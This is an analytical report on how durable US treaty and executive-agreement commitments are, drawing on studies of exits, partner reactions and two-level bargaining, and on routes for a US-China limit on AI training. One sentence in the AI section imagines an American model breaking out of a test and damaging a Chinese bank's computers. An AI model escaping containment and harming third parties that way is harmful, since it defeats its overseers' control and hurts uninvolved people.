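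The remaining agreements are overwhelmingly ones that presidents made under a general permission from Congress. Hathaway proposed a different kind, in which Congress approves the finished text, and she had found only a handful of those. Nyarko therefore shows that treaties outlast the executive agreements the United States usually makes, but it is still unclear whether they would outlast the kind Hathaway proposed.

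### Agreements that were meant to end

Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objected that Nyarko had left out the most important variable, how long the parties intended an agreement to last. Nyarko's method counts an agreement as a failure whenever it disappears from the State Department's list, even if it was a three-year agreement that both governments kept for the full three years.

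Many of the executive agreements in the data are of this kind. For decades the United States sold surplus crops to poorer countries under short agreements that listed the goods and quantities. It made four with Taiwan between 1957 and 1967. Some of the later ones left out tobacco and tallow, and the total value rose and fell with conditions. Each agreement ended on schedule, but the food aid relationship continued for a decade. A single permanent agreement would have suited both sides worse, because neither could have known in 1957 what Taiwan would need ten years later.

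A short term can even make a promise more believable. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 gave each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while fast-growing African producers wanted room to expand. They could agree because the quotas were temporary, and governments renegotiated them in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 percent over those two decades. The United States wanted to prop up Latin American economies during the Cold War but disliked fixing prices, and Koremenos doubts that it would have joined a permanent coffee cartel.

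She then looked at 76 agreements involving the United States, from a random worldwide sample of 234. Executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to deal with uncertain conditions, such as crop prices, and to have a fixed term. Seventy-six cases are too few to show how much of Nyarko's gap would have disappeared if he had adjusted for intended length, but they do show that the gap partly reflects what the negotiators wanted.

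The same problem affects treaties. START I, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty with the Soviet Union, expired at the end of its term in December 2009. Nyarko's source records it as an agreement that went out of force, although a partner that had relied on it for its full term would not have called its expiry a broken promise.

Koremenos also points out that a permanent treaty may require very little of its members. The United States belongs indefinitely to the convention against racial discrimination, which required few changes in US behavior. The coffee agreements were temporary, but they required the United States to police a cartel, contrary to its free-market principles. Measuring commitments by duration would rank the convention as the more serious one, even though it required less.

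### Is it the Senate vote that makes treaties last?

Even if Nyarko had adjusted for intended length, Senate approval might not be what makes treaties last, because presidents may choose the treaty process for promises that were likely to last anyway. A tax treaty with France would probably survive for decades whatever procedure the two governments used, because companies in both countries depend on it and no party campaigns against it.

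Nyarko answers in the published article that adjusting for subject hardly changes the result, so selection could explain the whole gap only if the differences between two tax agreements mattered more than those between a tax agreement and an arms control agreement. That is a reasonable argument, but his subject categories are very broad. He sorted 197 headings into 38 groups, and his defence group includes NATO and Open Skies alongside naval vessels and military missions. An alliance and the loan of a ship differ at least as much as a tax agreement and an extradition agreement.

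Nyarko measured how long agreements last partly because compliance is hard to define and measure across different subjects. That is a reasonable choice, but a government can also ignore an agreement for years without leaving it. In 2025, the United States stopped reporting its emissions while still a party to the Paris Agreement. Presidents also observed the limits of SALT II for years although it never came into force, and Nyarko's measure does not count that compliance. His data exclude political commitments such as the Iran deal.

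The period Nyarko studied matters most for a reader in 2026. He stopped in 2012 because the State Department did not publish separate lists for the next two years and he could not date when agreements ended. He counted only agreements signed from 1982 onwards, which excludes the Taiwan defence treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the Open Skies Treaty and the climate convention fall within his period and were in force in 2012, so they would count as successes. Trump has since left the first two and given notice of withdrawal from the third.

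Adding those three to the count of ended treaties would barely change an average based on about 400 treaties. That should worry foreign governments, because the average comes mostly from agreements on extradition, tax and legal assistance that no president had a reason to end. It would look almost the same if presidents abandoned every major arms control treaty on the list. Nyarko's 14 percent is a rough guide to the risk for a government signing a tax treaty, but it is nearly useless to one signing an agreement that the next presidential candidate may campaign against.

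### Elections and reliability

Political scientists have long disagreed about whether democracies keep their promises better than other governments. Some expect them to, because a democratic leader has to win support at home before making a promise and voters may punish a leader who breaks it. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch argued the opposite in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004), reasoning that different majorities form at different times, so the coalition that made a commitment may no longer be in power when it has to be honoured. They studied whether states came to the aid of allies at war and found that democracies were less reliable than other states.

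Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel reached a more favourable conclusion in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (2009). They studied alliances between 1919 and 1989 and found that autocracies were more likely to break their alliance commitments when a new leader depended on different groups in society from the previous one. Such changes made little difference in democracies.

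The two studies measure different things, since joining a war is a much harder test of an alliance than keeping it intact in peacetime. Neither settles how reliable American commitments are. The second suggests that in the average democracy, a new government usually keeps its predecessor's commitments. But it counts violations, and an American president who gives notice and leaves under an exit clause has not violated the treaty. A country could therefore score very well on that measure even if it often withdrew from treaties after elections.

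Changes of president also matter more when voters divide by party over the agreements. *Polarization, the Open Skies Treaty, and the Future of U.S. Treaty Commitments* reports that 67 percent of Republicans favoured leaving the Paris Agreement, while 80 percent of Democrats opposed it. On the Iran deal, 51 percent of Republicans supported withdrawal and 84 percent of Democrats opposed it.

The third exit, from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, is more surprising. Ronald Reagan, a Republican, signed the treaty, and the Senate approved it in 1988 with the bipartisan support that the two-thirds rule is supposed to produce. When Trump withdrew three decades later, 73 percent of Republicans supported him and 74 percent of Democrats were opposed. The Senate's agreement did not stop voters from dividing over the treaty as sharply as they did over the Paris Agreement, which never had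 a Senate vote.

### What partners do after a country leaves

In *Damaged Relations*, Averell Schmidt (2023) found that after a country left a treaty, the other members made 7 to 8 percent fewer agreements with it, while countries outside the treaty showed no significant change.

Schmidt used the United Nations' treaty records. Between 1945 and 2010, states ratified 2,579 multilateral treaties 74,255 times and left them unilaterally 572 times, fewer than one exit for every hundred ratifications. Because one exit from a treaty makes others more likely, he studied only the first exit from each treaty, which left 222 cases.

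Schmidt used difference-in-differences. Suppose that after an exit the remaining members ratify 10 percent fewer treaties with the leaver than before, and non-members ratify 2 percent fewer over the same years. The 2 percent drop is roughly what would have happened anyway, so subtracting it leaves 8 percent as the effect of the exit. In an earlier version of the paper, Schmidt put the actual effect at 7.9 percent over the seven years after an exit. A partner that would otherwise have ratified 50 treaties with the leaver would ratify about 46.

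This result fits poorly with the usual theory of reputation. Every government can see when a country leaves a treaty, so if an exit revealed that the country was unreliable, outsiders should become as wary as members. Schmidt's explanation is that governments learn mostly from what happens to them. The remaining members lose something when a country leaves, and they also have to defend the treaty in public, which draws them into the dispute. When the United States left the Iran deal, the other participants said they were disappointed and reaffirmed their own commitment to it. Australia's prime minister, whose country was not a participant, expressed regret and noted that Trump had long promised to leave.

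Warning partners before leaving an agreement does not seem to prevent the damage. France's NATO allies knew that it intended to leave the alliance's agreement on the status of foreign forces in 1966, but they still reacted angrily and tried to punish it. American officials may be right that a partner should have seen an exit coming, but they should not expect the partner to be less annoyed.

The method works only if members and non-members were heading in the same direction before the exit. If a country was already quarrelling with its fellow members, the quarrel could explain both the exit and the later lack of cooperation. Such a quarrel would normally show up before the country leaves, which is partly why Schmidt compares the years before and after the exit. He also found that the drop did not come from changes in the leaver's own behaviour.

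Partners' reactions also depend on the type of treaty. Members cooperated less in the same field after every type of exit, but only exits from security and economic agreements reduced cooperation in other fields. Those exits hurt particular partners directly, whereas the harm from leaving an environmental treaty is spread across the world and over many years. On this evidence, leaving the Paris Agreement should damage American trade or defence talks less than leaving Open Skies. But exits that attract more public attention do more damage, and few have attracted more than the American departures from Paris.

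The study is hard to apply to the United States for several reasons. It covers all countries and ends before the exits of Trump's two terms. It leaves out two-party treaties, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, because nobody else remains bound when one side leaves. The governments that did not react to an exit were those outside the treaty, but almost every country belongs to the climate convention, so hardly any would be outsiders to that exit. A count of ratifications also does not measure the conditions partners set for cooperating. A government that still signs with the United States might ask for a shorter agreement or payment up front, and the number of agreements would stay the same.

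An 8 percent reduction is also a weak deterrent. A president who dislikes a treaty will rarely keep it to protect four ratifications over the next seven years, most of which would happen under a successor.

In a second study of United Nations records, Schmidt found that a withdrawal pushes the remaining members to reform the treaty so that it keeps working, but the bad feeling it causes slows reform of other treaties. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) found that withdrawals generally do not cause international organisations to collapse. The departure of a founding member can hasten an organisation's end, but when an economically powerful state leaves, the organisation seems more likely to survive, often because it reforms or the state returns. The United States is both powerful and a founder of many of the bodies it has left, so the two findings suggest opposite effects on those bodies'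 survival.

Nobody yet has a comparable estimate for a country that leaves many agreements at once. Good Authority's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* lists the Paris Agreement, UNESCO and the UN Human Rights Council among dozens of American exits in Trump's second term. If Schmidt is right that governments learn from their own losses, a country that belonged to ten of them has had ten occasions to learn. The later exits might do less damage, because the partner has already lowered its expectations, or they might convince governments that the first exit was not an exception.

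## Institutional constraint, bad faith or changing preferences

When the United States fails to ratify an agreement, or leaves one, a government that lost something as a result has to decide what to expect next time. It might conclude that American leaders wanted to keep the promise but could not get the approval they needed at home (institutional constraint), that they never meant to keep it (bad faith), or that they meant it but a later American government with different aims chose to leave (changing preferences). More than one of these explanations can be true of the same case.

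### Putnam's two-level game

The theory behind institutional constraint comes from political scientist Robert Putnam, whose *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) compared international bargaining to a game that each leader plays at two tables at once. Foreign leaders sit at one table, and legislators, party colleagues and interest groups at the other. Putnam called the set of agreements that would win approval at home a country's "win-set". Two governments can make a deal that both will ratify only if their win-sets overlap.

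Suppose the United States is negotiating over how many of its missiles it will scrap, and the other country insists on at least 200. If a simple majority of the Senate would accept up to 300, a deal is possible at any number from 200 to 300. A two-thirds vote requires the support of more reluctant senators, who might accept only 240. That narrows the range to between 200 and 240, which is better for the United States. But if approval took ninety votes and the ninetieth senator would accept only 180, no deal would be possible.

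A small win-set also raises the risk of what Putnam called involuntary defection, when a leader cannot keep a promise because he fails to win approval at home. Voluntary defection means breaking a promise he could have kept. One of Putnam's examples of involuntary defection is from the 1960s trade talks, when American negotiators agreed to abolish a method of valuing imports but Congress refused to abolish it. Putnam thought the two-thirds rule made other countries warier of dealing with the United States.

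In his main case, an American president kept his promise. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, Jimmy Carter promised to free domestic oil prices, which Congress had long opposed, while West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies. They did so more than six months before Carter acted, so he could have benefited without keeping his promise. In April 1979 he decided to lift the price controls gradually by administrative action.

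Putnam conceded in a footnote that negotiators who knew exactly what their legislatures would accept would never send them an agreement that was sure to fail. Purely involuntary defection therefore happens only when somebody has misjudged the votes. If the votes were easy to count beforehand, a partner should ask why the president signed.

### What each explanation predicts

Putnam warned that outsiders may struggle to tell voluntary from involuntary defection, because a leader who deliberately breaks a promise has a reason to blame the legislature. A president's actions are therefore stronger evidence than his statements, especially when he has to give something up to take them.

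| | Institutional constraint | Bad faith | Changing preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort to win approval | Early and costly, aimed at the missing votes | None, or mostly for show | Real effort by the president who signed, none by a successor |
| Conduct while approval is pending | Keeps the limits even at some cost | Keeps them when that is cheap, and cheats if it can hide it | Keeps them until policy changes |
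| Timing of failure or exit | At the vote, or when the votes run out | Soon after the partner has delivered its side | Often soon after an election, through any exit clause |
| Reasons given | The missing votes, and what would win them | Shifting reasons, or blame for a Senate nobody asked | Open objections to the agreement itself |

These predictions fit five American cases as follows.

| Case | Effort to win approval | Conduct before or without Senate approval | Failure or exit | Main reasons given | Best explanation |
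|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban | Little for two years, then a late campaign | No nuclear explosions | Senate defeat under the president who signed | Ageing warheads, weak verification | Constraint in 1999, preferences under later presidents who opposed ratification |
| SALT II | Carter submitted it, then asked for a delay | Carter and Reagan both kept to the ceilings | Reagan exceeded them in 1986 | Soviet violations | Preferences, and a response to Soviet conduct |
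| Iran deal | Obama sought no treaty vote | Sanctions relief from January 2016 | Trump left in 2018 | Expiry dates, no limits on missiles | Preferences |
| Paris Agreement | Obama sought no vote | Partial action on emissions | Trump left in both his terms | Cost to the American economy | Preferences |
| Climate framework convention | Senate consent within a month | Ratified six days after the vote | Notice of withdrawal 33 years later | Contrary to American interests | Preferences |

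Changing preferences explain most of the cases in the table, and institutional constraint explains only some of them. The Senate did not cause the US exits from the Iran deal, the Paris Agreement or the climate convention, but fear of Senate rejection explains why Obama made the first two in forms that were easy to leave.

SALT II is harder to classify. Reagan kept to its ceilings and later dropped them, so preferences can change without an election. He also accused the Soviet Union of cheating, and none of the three explanations covers a government that stops complying because its partner did. Since an accusation of cheating is also a convenient pretext, it should carry more weight when the accuser publishes evidence that others can check.

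Bad faith is not the best explanation for any of the five agreements in the table. The evidence for bad faith is stronger for two agreements outside the table, the Kyoto Protocol and the 2026 memorandum with Iran.

### Kyoto and the suspicion of a doomed promise

The Kyoto Protocol is a puzzle for Putnam's theory because the Senate had voted 95–0 against such an agreement months before the conference. In *Why the United States did not become a party*, Hovi, Sprinz and Bang (2010) put three possible explanations to 26 German, Norwegian and American participants and observers. The first was that other delegations thought the Senate was bluffing, the second that the Europeans preferred an ambitious agreement without the United States to a weak one with it, and the third that the Clinton administration had given up on Senate approval and wanted an agreement that would make it look climate-friendly.

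The last answer got the most support and the harshest criticism. Its supporters pointed out that the American delegation had held out for keeping emissions at their 1990 level until Vice President Al Gore arrived and told it to be more flexible. A German interviewee summed up the administration's thinking as "The agreement will not be ratifiable, but who cares?" An American said that hundreds of people had worked on the international talks, while the administration made no comparable effort on domestic policy.

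Others answered that Clinton and Gore cared about the climate and kept trying to make the agreement acceptable. After Kyoto they pressed developing countries to adopt targets, and they signed the protocol within a day of Argentina's promise to do so. One interviewee said that at later talks in The Hague they were still seeking a weaker version that the Senate might ratify. They also did not send the protocol to the Senate, which would have been the obvious way to blame Republicans for killing it.

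The interviews took place about a decade later. Most interviewees were guessing at someone else's motives, and even the Americans disagreed. The evidence supports the limited criticism that the administration signed a promise it had little prospect of keeping and did too little at home to improve its chances. It is weaker evidence of deception, because Clinton openly held the protocol back from the Senate.

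### Iran's accusations and the American defence

Iran's leaders make the charge of bad faith most bluntly. In April 2021 Ali Khamenei, then supreme leader, said the Americans had "broken their promises tens of times" and must lift sanctions before Iran did anything (The Iran Primer). In March 2025 he said Trump's offer of talks was meant to deceive world opinion (Iran International's *Khamenei says talks pointless with deal-breaker Trump* (2025)). By June 2026, after new American air strikes, Iran was describing broken promises as part of the American government's nature, according to Iranian state media (Press TV's *Attacks on Iran reflect US’s commitment-violating nature* (2026)).

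Ali Khamenei's complaint about the 2015 deal does not establish bad faith, because the president who left it had campaigned against it and had never promised to keep it. Bad faith is harder to rule out in 2026. American and Israeli forces attacked Iran during talks in February, and the United States and Iran were exchanging strikes within weeks of the June memorandum, which Trump himself had signed. There had been no intervening election or Senate obstruction. The new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, said that Trump's signature was "utterly worthless" (Reuters' *Iran’s Supreme Leader says US breaches show Trump’s signature is ‘worthless’* (2026)).

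The memorandum's collapse fits bad faith better than any case in the table does, but a quarrel in which each side answered the other's violations would look much the same. Both governments broke the ceasefire. Fortune (2026) reported that the American military called its strikes in May defensive and said it had hit missile launch sites and boats laying mines, while Iran called the strikes a sign of "bad faith and unreliability". Secretary of State Marco Rubio has accused Iran of squandering repeated chances for an agreement, an accusation Iran's foreign ministry rejected in Press TV's *Baghaei to Rubio* (2026). The United States also paused its oil sanctions days after the signing, which it had no need to do if it never meant to deliver anything.

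Iran's statements also have a use in bargaining. Putnam observed that a government can gain by pretending to doubt whether its partner will deliver, because the partner may then offer more. The Australian broadcaster SBS reported that Iran wanted some of its frozen assets released before it would discuss its nuclear programme in substance. Mojtaba Khamenei authorised direct talks in June, a month before he called Trump's signature worthless, according to Axios' *Iran's supreme leader says he authorized deal, direct talks with U.S* (2026). His government may have agreed to talk because it trusted the United States a little, or because it was at war and had few alternatives.

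Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that in arms control with the Soviet Union, American institutions "precluded any form of cheating while agreements were in effect". They give no evidence for this, and the claim would be too strong if applied to American agreements in general. The execution of José Medellín and the failure to report emissions in 2025 both breached obligations then in force, though both breaches were open and neither involved arms control. Congressional oversight, a free press and staff who might talk plausibly make a large weapons programme hard to hide in the United States.

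Even if Dodge and Hochberg are right, their defence covers only agreements in force, while critics of the American record mostly complain about exits. Responsible Statecraft mainly blames the alternation of the parties in power and the Senate's inability to approve new treaties. It also cites Libya, which gave up its unconventional weapons programmes in 2003 and then saw the United States help overthrow its government in 2011. Both accounts could be accurate if the United States rarely cheats in secret on agreements it has joined but often withdraws from them openly.

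### How much should one event change a partner's mind?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows which events should change a partner's view. Take a foreign government that is undecided between institutional constraint and bad faith and gives each a probability of 0.5. It then sees the United States observe the limits of a treaty the Senate has not approved. Suppose it thinks this would happen with probability 0.8 under constraint and 0.3 under bad faith. These numbers are invented for illustration. Its new belief in constraint is

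(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73.

Next, the Senate rejects the treaty. If rejection was equally likely whether or not the president was sincere, the two probabilities cancel out and the belief that the president was sincere stays at 0.73. Senators vote for their own reasons, so a defeat alone reveals little about what the president wanted.

A Senate defeat may mislead observers about why a treaty failed. Putnam cites evidence that perhaps 80 percent of senators would have accepted the Treaty of Versailles with certain reservations, which Britain and France could also accept. President Woodrow Wilson refused, telling the French ambassador, "I shall consent to nothing." The treaty's rejection, which looks like a plain case of institutional constraint, may therefore also reflect Wilson's own choice. A defeat would be evidence of bad faith if insincere presidents tended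 to sign treaties they knew the Senate would reject, as some of the Kyoto interviewees suspected.

The result also depends on the partner's initial belief. A government that initially gives constraint a probability of only 0.25, as Iran might, would raise it to about 0.47 after seeing the same restraint. Restraint is less informative when it requires little sacrifice. If the limits were very easy to observe, the probability of restraint might be 0.9 under constraint and 0.8 under bad faith, and an undecided government would move only from 0.5 to 0.53. By this reasoning, the American testing moratorium, which required little sacrifice, is weaker evidence of constraint than the submarine Reagan gave up to stay within the SALT II limits.

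Secret cheating would have a much larger effect. Suppose the government whose belief in constraint had reached 0.73 discovers a hidden violation. If it had put the probability of such a violation at 0.02 under constraint and 0.3 under bad faith, its belief in constraint would fall to about 0.15.

The example leaves out changing preferences. To include them, a partner would need a third probability for each event, and an exit soon after an election would be strong evidence for this explanation.

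### Is the Senate's refusal an American choice?

One objection to the idea of involuntary defection is that the Senate is part of the American state. A foreign government makes agreements with the United States, so if one branch of the US government refuses, the country has refused. On this view, a president cannot excuse the refusal by blaming the Senate.

This is largely right as a point about responsibility. Voters chose those senators, and Americans have kept the two-thirds rule for more than two centuries. Congress can also remove such obstacles when it wants to. After the failure over import valuation, it passed a trade law in 1974 that guaranteed a straight yes-or-no vote on later trade agreements, partly to reassure other countries. Each time a president signs a treaty he cannot get through the Senate, the excuse that he was powerless gets weaker, because he knew the rule when he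 signed.

The objection is less useful for predicting what the United States will do. Putnam thought "the state" should be a plural noun, because the people who run a government usually disagree about what the country's interests are. A partner that treats the United States as one person with one intention will miss that the president wants the treaty and 34 senators do not. The United States did not promise the Senate's consent when it signed, so a refusal disappoints the partner but does not break the treaty.

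### Using the Senate as a bargaining tool

Presidents can also benefit from a difficult Senate. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a negotiator's power often rests on "a manifest inability to make concessions". In the missile example, the two-thirds rule ruled out every number above 240, which helped the United States. Political scientists call this idea the Schelling conjecture. During the Panama Canal talks, the American secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least sixty-seven senators would have to accept the treaty.

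Theorists have tested the conjecture in mathematical models, with mixed results. Humphreys found in *Strategic Ratification* that it holds widely when failing to agree would leave everyone worse off and the legislature can reject one offer in the hope of a better one. It can fail if the negotiators are very impatient and what they are bargaining over is hard to divide. Tarar (2001) noted in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* that most earlier models constrained only one negotiator, and analysed a model in which both face ratification at home. The other side's institutions can also put the United States at a disadvantage. A study of US trade talks with the European Union, co-authored by Meunier, attributes the EU's frequent successes to the bargaining power its institutions give its negotiators.

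The advantage does not prove bad faith. A negotiator who truthfully reports what the Senate will accept gives the other side useful information, and Panama got a treaty that the Senate approved. A negotiator acts in bad faith by inventing Senate opposition, or by accepting concessions meant to win senators' votes and then not seeking those votes.

Other governments often cannot tell whether an American warning about the Senate is real or a bluff. Senator Robert Byrd later described the 1997 climate resolution as an effort to "strengthen the hand of the administration". A Norwegian told Hovi and colleagues that European delegations suspected the Americans of "hiding behind the Senate". Such suspicion is risky because governments that mistake a real warning for a bluff may insist on terms the Senate will reject. At Kyoto the Europeans still conceded emissions trading and other flexible arrangements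 that the United States wanted, but the United States did not join the protocol.

### When the motive matters

A partner might reasonably not care why the United States fails to deliver. If an American failure would cost the partner $100 million and has a 40 percent chance, the expected loss is $40 million whether the cause is a Senate vote, an election or a lie. To decide whether to accept a finished agreement with fixed terms, the partner needs to know only the probability of failure.

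A treaty partner needs to know why the United States might not carry out a treaty in order to decide which terms to ask for. Suppose the risk is 40 percent, and all of it comes from the chance that the Senate will refuse consent. The partner can then wait for American ratification before it carries out its own side, and its expected loss falls to almost nothing. If the risk is instead that the next president will leave the treaty, waiting does not help, because the exit would come after ratification. The partner would do better with a long notice period for withdrawal, or with an exchange in small steps so that neither side ever does much more than the other. It might also look for American companies that would lose money from an exit and would lobby against one.

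Neither ratification nor a notice period protects a treaty partner much against bad faith, since a government that plans to cheat can ratify and stay in. The partner needs inspections, and it should avoid steps it cannot reverse. Those safeguards are expensive and intrusive, and demanding them of a sincere government may lose the partner a good agreement. But if it wrongly assumes sincerity, it may not discover the cheating until it has given up its own weapons.

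The reason for a failure also affects what a partner should learn from it. After a Senate defeat, the partner can count the votes for its own treaty, which may be on a less disputed subject. After an exit that followed an election, it should look at what the opposition party says about the proposed agreement. Proof of secret cheating would give it reason to doubt every promise from the same government, including those that need no Senate vote and have bipartisan support.

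A government that cannot work out American motives can ask for payment first, as Iran did with its frozen assets. It then keeps the money even if the Senate rejects the agreement, a new president abandons it or the current president never meant to honor it. But the United States risks paying a partner that does not deliver.

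## What a partner could rely on in a US commitment on artificial intelligence

The United States has made several promises to China about artificial intelligence since 2024, all of them political commitments. None limits what American companies may build. A government that wanted such a limit could seek it by the same routes as a commitment on missiles or emissions, with the same risks. It would also face the difficulty that private companies train the most capable models, so a president's promise to restrain them is worth little unless American law lets the president do it.

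### What the United States and China have agreed

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government reported this in its own account of the meeting, but the leaders signed nothing, and Biden had nine weeks left in office. Neither government gave up much by making the promise, because the Pentagon had announced the same rule for American forces in 2022 and neither side wanted a computer to start a nuclear war. Even if the promise lasts for decades, a partner could learn little from it about whether a harder one would last.

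The United States and China held formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024 but did not agree to resume them until Donald Trump visited Beijing two years later. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said the new talks would look for "best practices" to keep advanced models away from non-state groups, Semafor reported.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report, quotes the texts each government published after Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. Both announce a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents, but the next exchange is due "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one. According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence",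 Trump's preferred name. The Chinese text called it AI.

American negotiators had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security, but the White House did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear what each side would tell the other. If an American model broke out of a test and damaged a Chinese bank's computers, and the United States did not alert China, China could not easily accuse it of breaking its promise. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, though the summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

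Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. He described the agreement in two ways, saying that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that "no major military operation" should begin without a human. Under the second, narrower version, a drone could choose its own targets as long as a person had ordered the campaign.

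The Chinese accounts do not record this agreement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua's longer Chinese report adds that Trump named superintelligence, farm products and energy as fields for more cooperation. Neither report mentions a rule for military decisions. China may still accept Bessent's account, since official reports of such meetings leave things out. But a later American president could say that Trump had agreed only to the narrow version, and China would have no joint text to cite against that claim.

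Trump and Xi did issue a joint declaration with Vladimir Putin that day. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that it promised talks on nuclear risks without setting a date and contained no arms control commitments. Trump and Xi are due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they are expected to discuss tariffs.

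### Who wants a stronger agreement

The Trump administration does not currently want binding international rules on AI. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). After the September summit, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported.

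On 23 September, seventeen Democratic senators led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wrote to Trump, asking him to seek a formal agreement with China on how companies and governments develop, test and use advanced AI. They wanted the two countries to discuss ways of checking compliance, citing nuclear agreements with the Soviet Union as a model, and asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) notes that Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, was separately pressing Trump to restrict China's access to American chips.

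Some specialists think a formal agreement is the wrong aim for now. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the talks to remain a modest exchange of technical practices that excludes export controls. This approach has some merit on reliability, because once American engineers explain how they stop a model from helping to make a weapon, China has the information whatever the next president does. But such an exchange would not stop anyone from training a more dangerous model.

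### One promise, four routes

The United States could promise to limit the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The ban would be severe, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computing as the proposed limit.

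**An Article II treaty** would need 67 votes if every senator voted. In the Senate that convenes in January 2027, all 44 Republicans and the 17 Democrats who signed the letter would make 61 votes, six short. Both houses would probably also have to pass a law to bind companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed such a law too, so it is a better guide to the delay than New START, which restricted only the government's own weapons. Ratifying the convention and passing its law took more than five years from signature. A president could later withdraw from an AI treaty, as presidents have from others.

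**A congressional-executive agreement** would need majorities in both houses and, in practice, 60 senators to end a filibuster. Sixty-one senators, too few to approve a treaty, could therefore pass it if the House agreed. A single bill could approve the agreement, enact the limit on training, set penalties for companies and give inspectors a right of entry. The American trade agreement with Peru took more than a year from signature to approval, and an AI agreement with China would be far more controversial. Opponents might argue, as John Yoo did about arms control, that limits on military AI belong in a treaty. Congress has a stronger claim to regulate commercial training because of its power over commerce.

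Executive action under existing statutes needs no vote and can take effect within days. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, an American AI company, to withdraw its two most advanced models, which it restored on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how the government came to control releases in practice, although Trump's executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

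The Anthropic case shows that a president can act against a leading laboratory without going to Congress, but it is less clear that he could use the same power to enforce a limit on training. Export controls govern who may receive a technology, including foreign employees in the United States. They are better suited to a model that foreigners can use over the internet than to one that a company trains in Texas for use by its own American staff. A company might also sue. The Supreme Court suspended Barack Obama's Clean Power Plan before it could take effect, and a president who interpreted an old statute as allowing him to cap AI training would run a similar risk.

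The 19 days between the withdrawal and the return of Anthropic's models also show how quickly the executive can change course. An earlier rule, which only required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, lasted less than fifteen months. Biden issued it in October 2023 under a Korean War statute about defence production, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

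**A political commitment** is the quickest option and the weakest. At a summit, Trump could announce a limit on AI training, but companies would have no legal duty to follow it. They might comply voluntarily, especially if their rivals did too, but any company could later stop, and the president could withdraw the commitment.

| Route | Votes needed | Likely delay | Power over private laboratories | Ease of reversal |
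|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | 67 senators if all vote, then both houses for a statute | One to several years | Strong, once Congress passes the statute | President can give notice alone in practice, but only Congress can repeal the statute |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Majorities in both houses, usually with 60 senators | A year or more | Strong, through the same bill | As for a treaty |
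| Executive action under existing statutes | None | Days to months | Strong over exports, doubtful over training | A new order, sometimes within days |
| Political commitment | None | None | None, unless companies volunteer | A speech |

A president could also use the routes in sequence, announcing the limit, enforcing what he can under existing law, and then asking Congress to make it permanent. The partner would get some restraint early and might get a firmer commitment later. However, the president might lose interest in the bill once the summit is over.

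### How many elections can a promise survive?

Suppose each presidential election leads to a reversal with probability r, whatever happened at earlier elections. The probability that a promise survives n elections is then

(1 − r)ⁿ

If r = 0.3, the chance that the promise survives is 0.70 after one election, 0.49 after two and 0.34 after three. The 0.3 is only an illustration. The White House changed party in six of the nine presidential elections from 1992 to 2024, or about 67 percent. If a new party dropped this kind of promise 45 percent of the time, and a party that stayed in office never did, r would be 0.67 × 0.45, or about 0.3.

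A partner can do little about how often Americans change the party in power, but it can try to lower the chance that a new party would drop the promise. If a statute cut that chance from 45 to 15 percent, r would fall to 0.1, and the promise would have a 73 percent chance of surviving three elections.

The partner will not know r in advance. Suppose it thinks r is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, so the average is still 0.3. The chance that the promise survives one election is still 0.70, but the chance that it survives three is 0.43, the average of 0.73 and 0.125. This is higher than the 0.34 for a known r of 0.3 because a promise that survives one change of president is more likely to be one with an r of 0.1. A partner might therefore hold back its largest concessions until the agreement has outlasted the president who made it.

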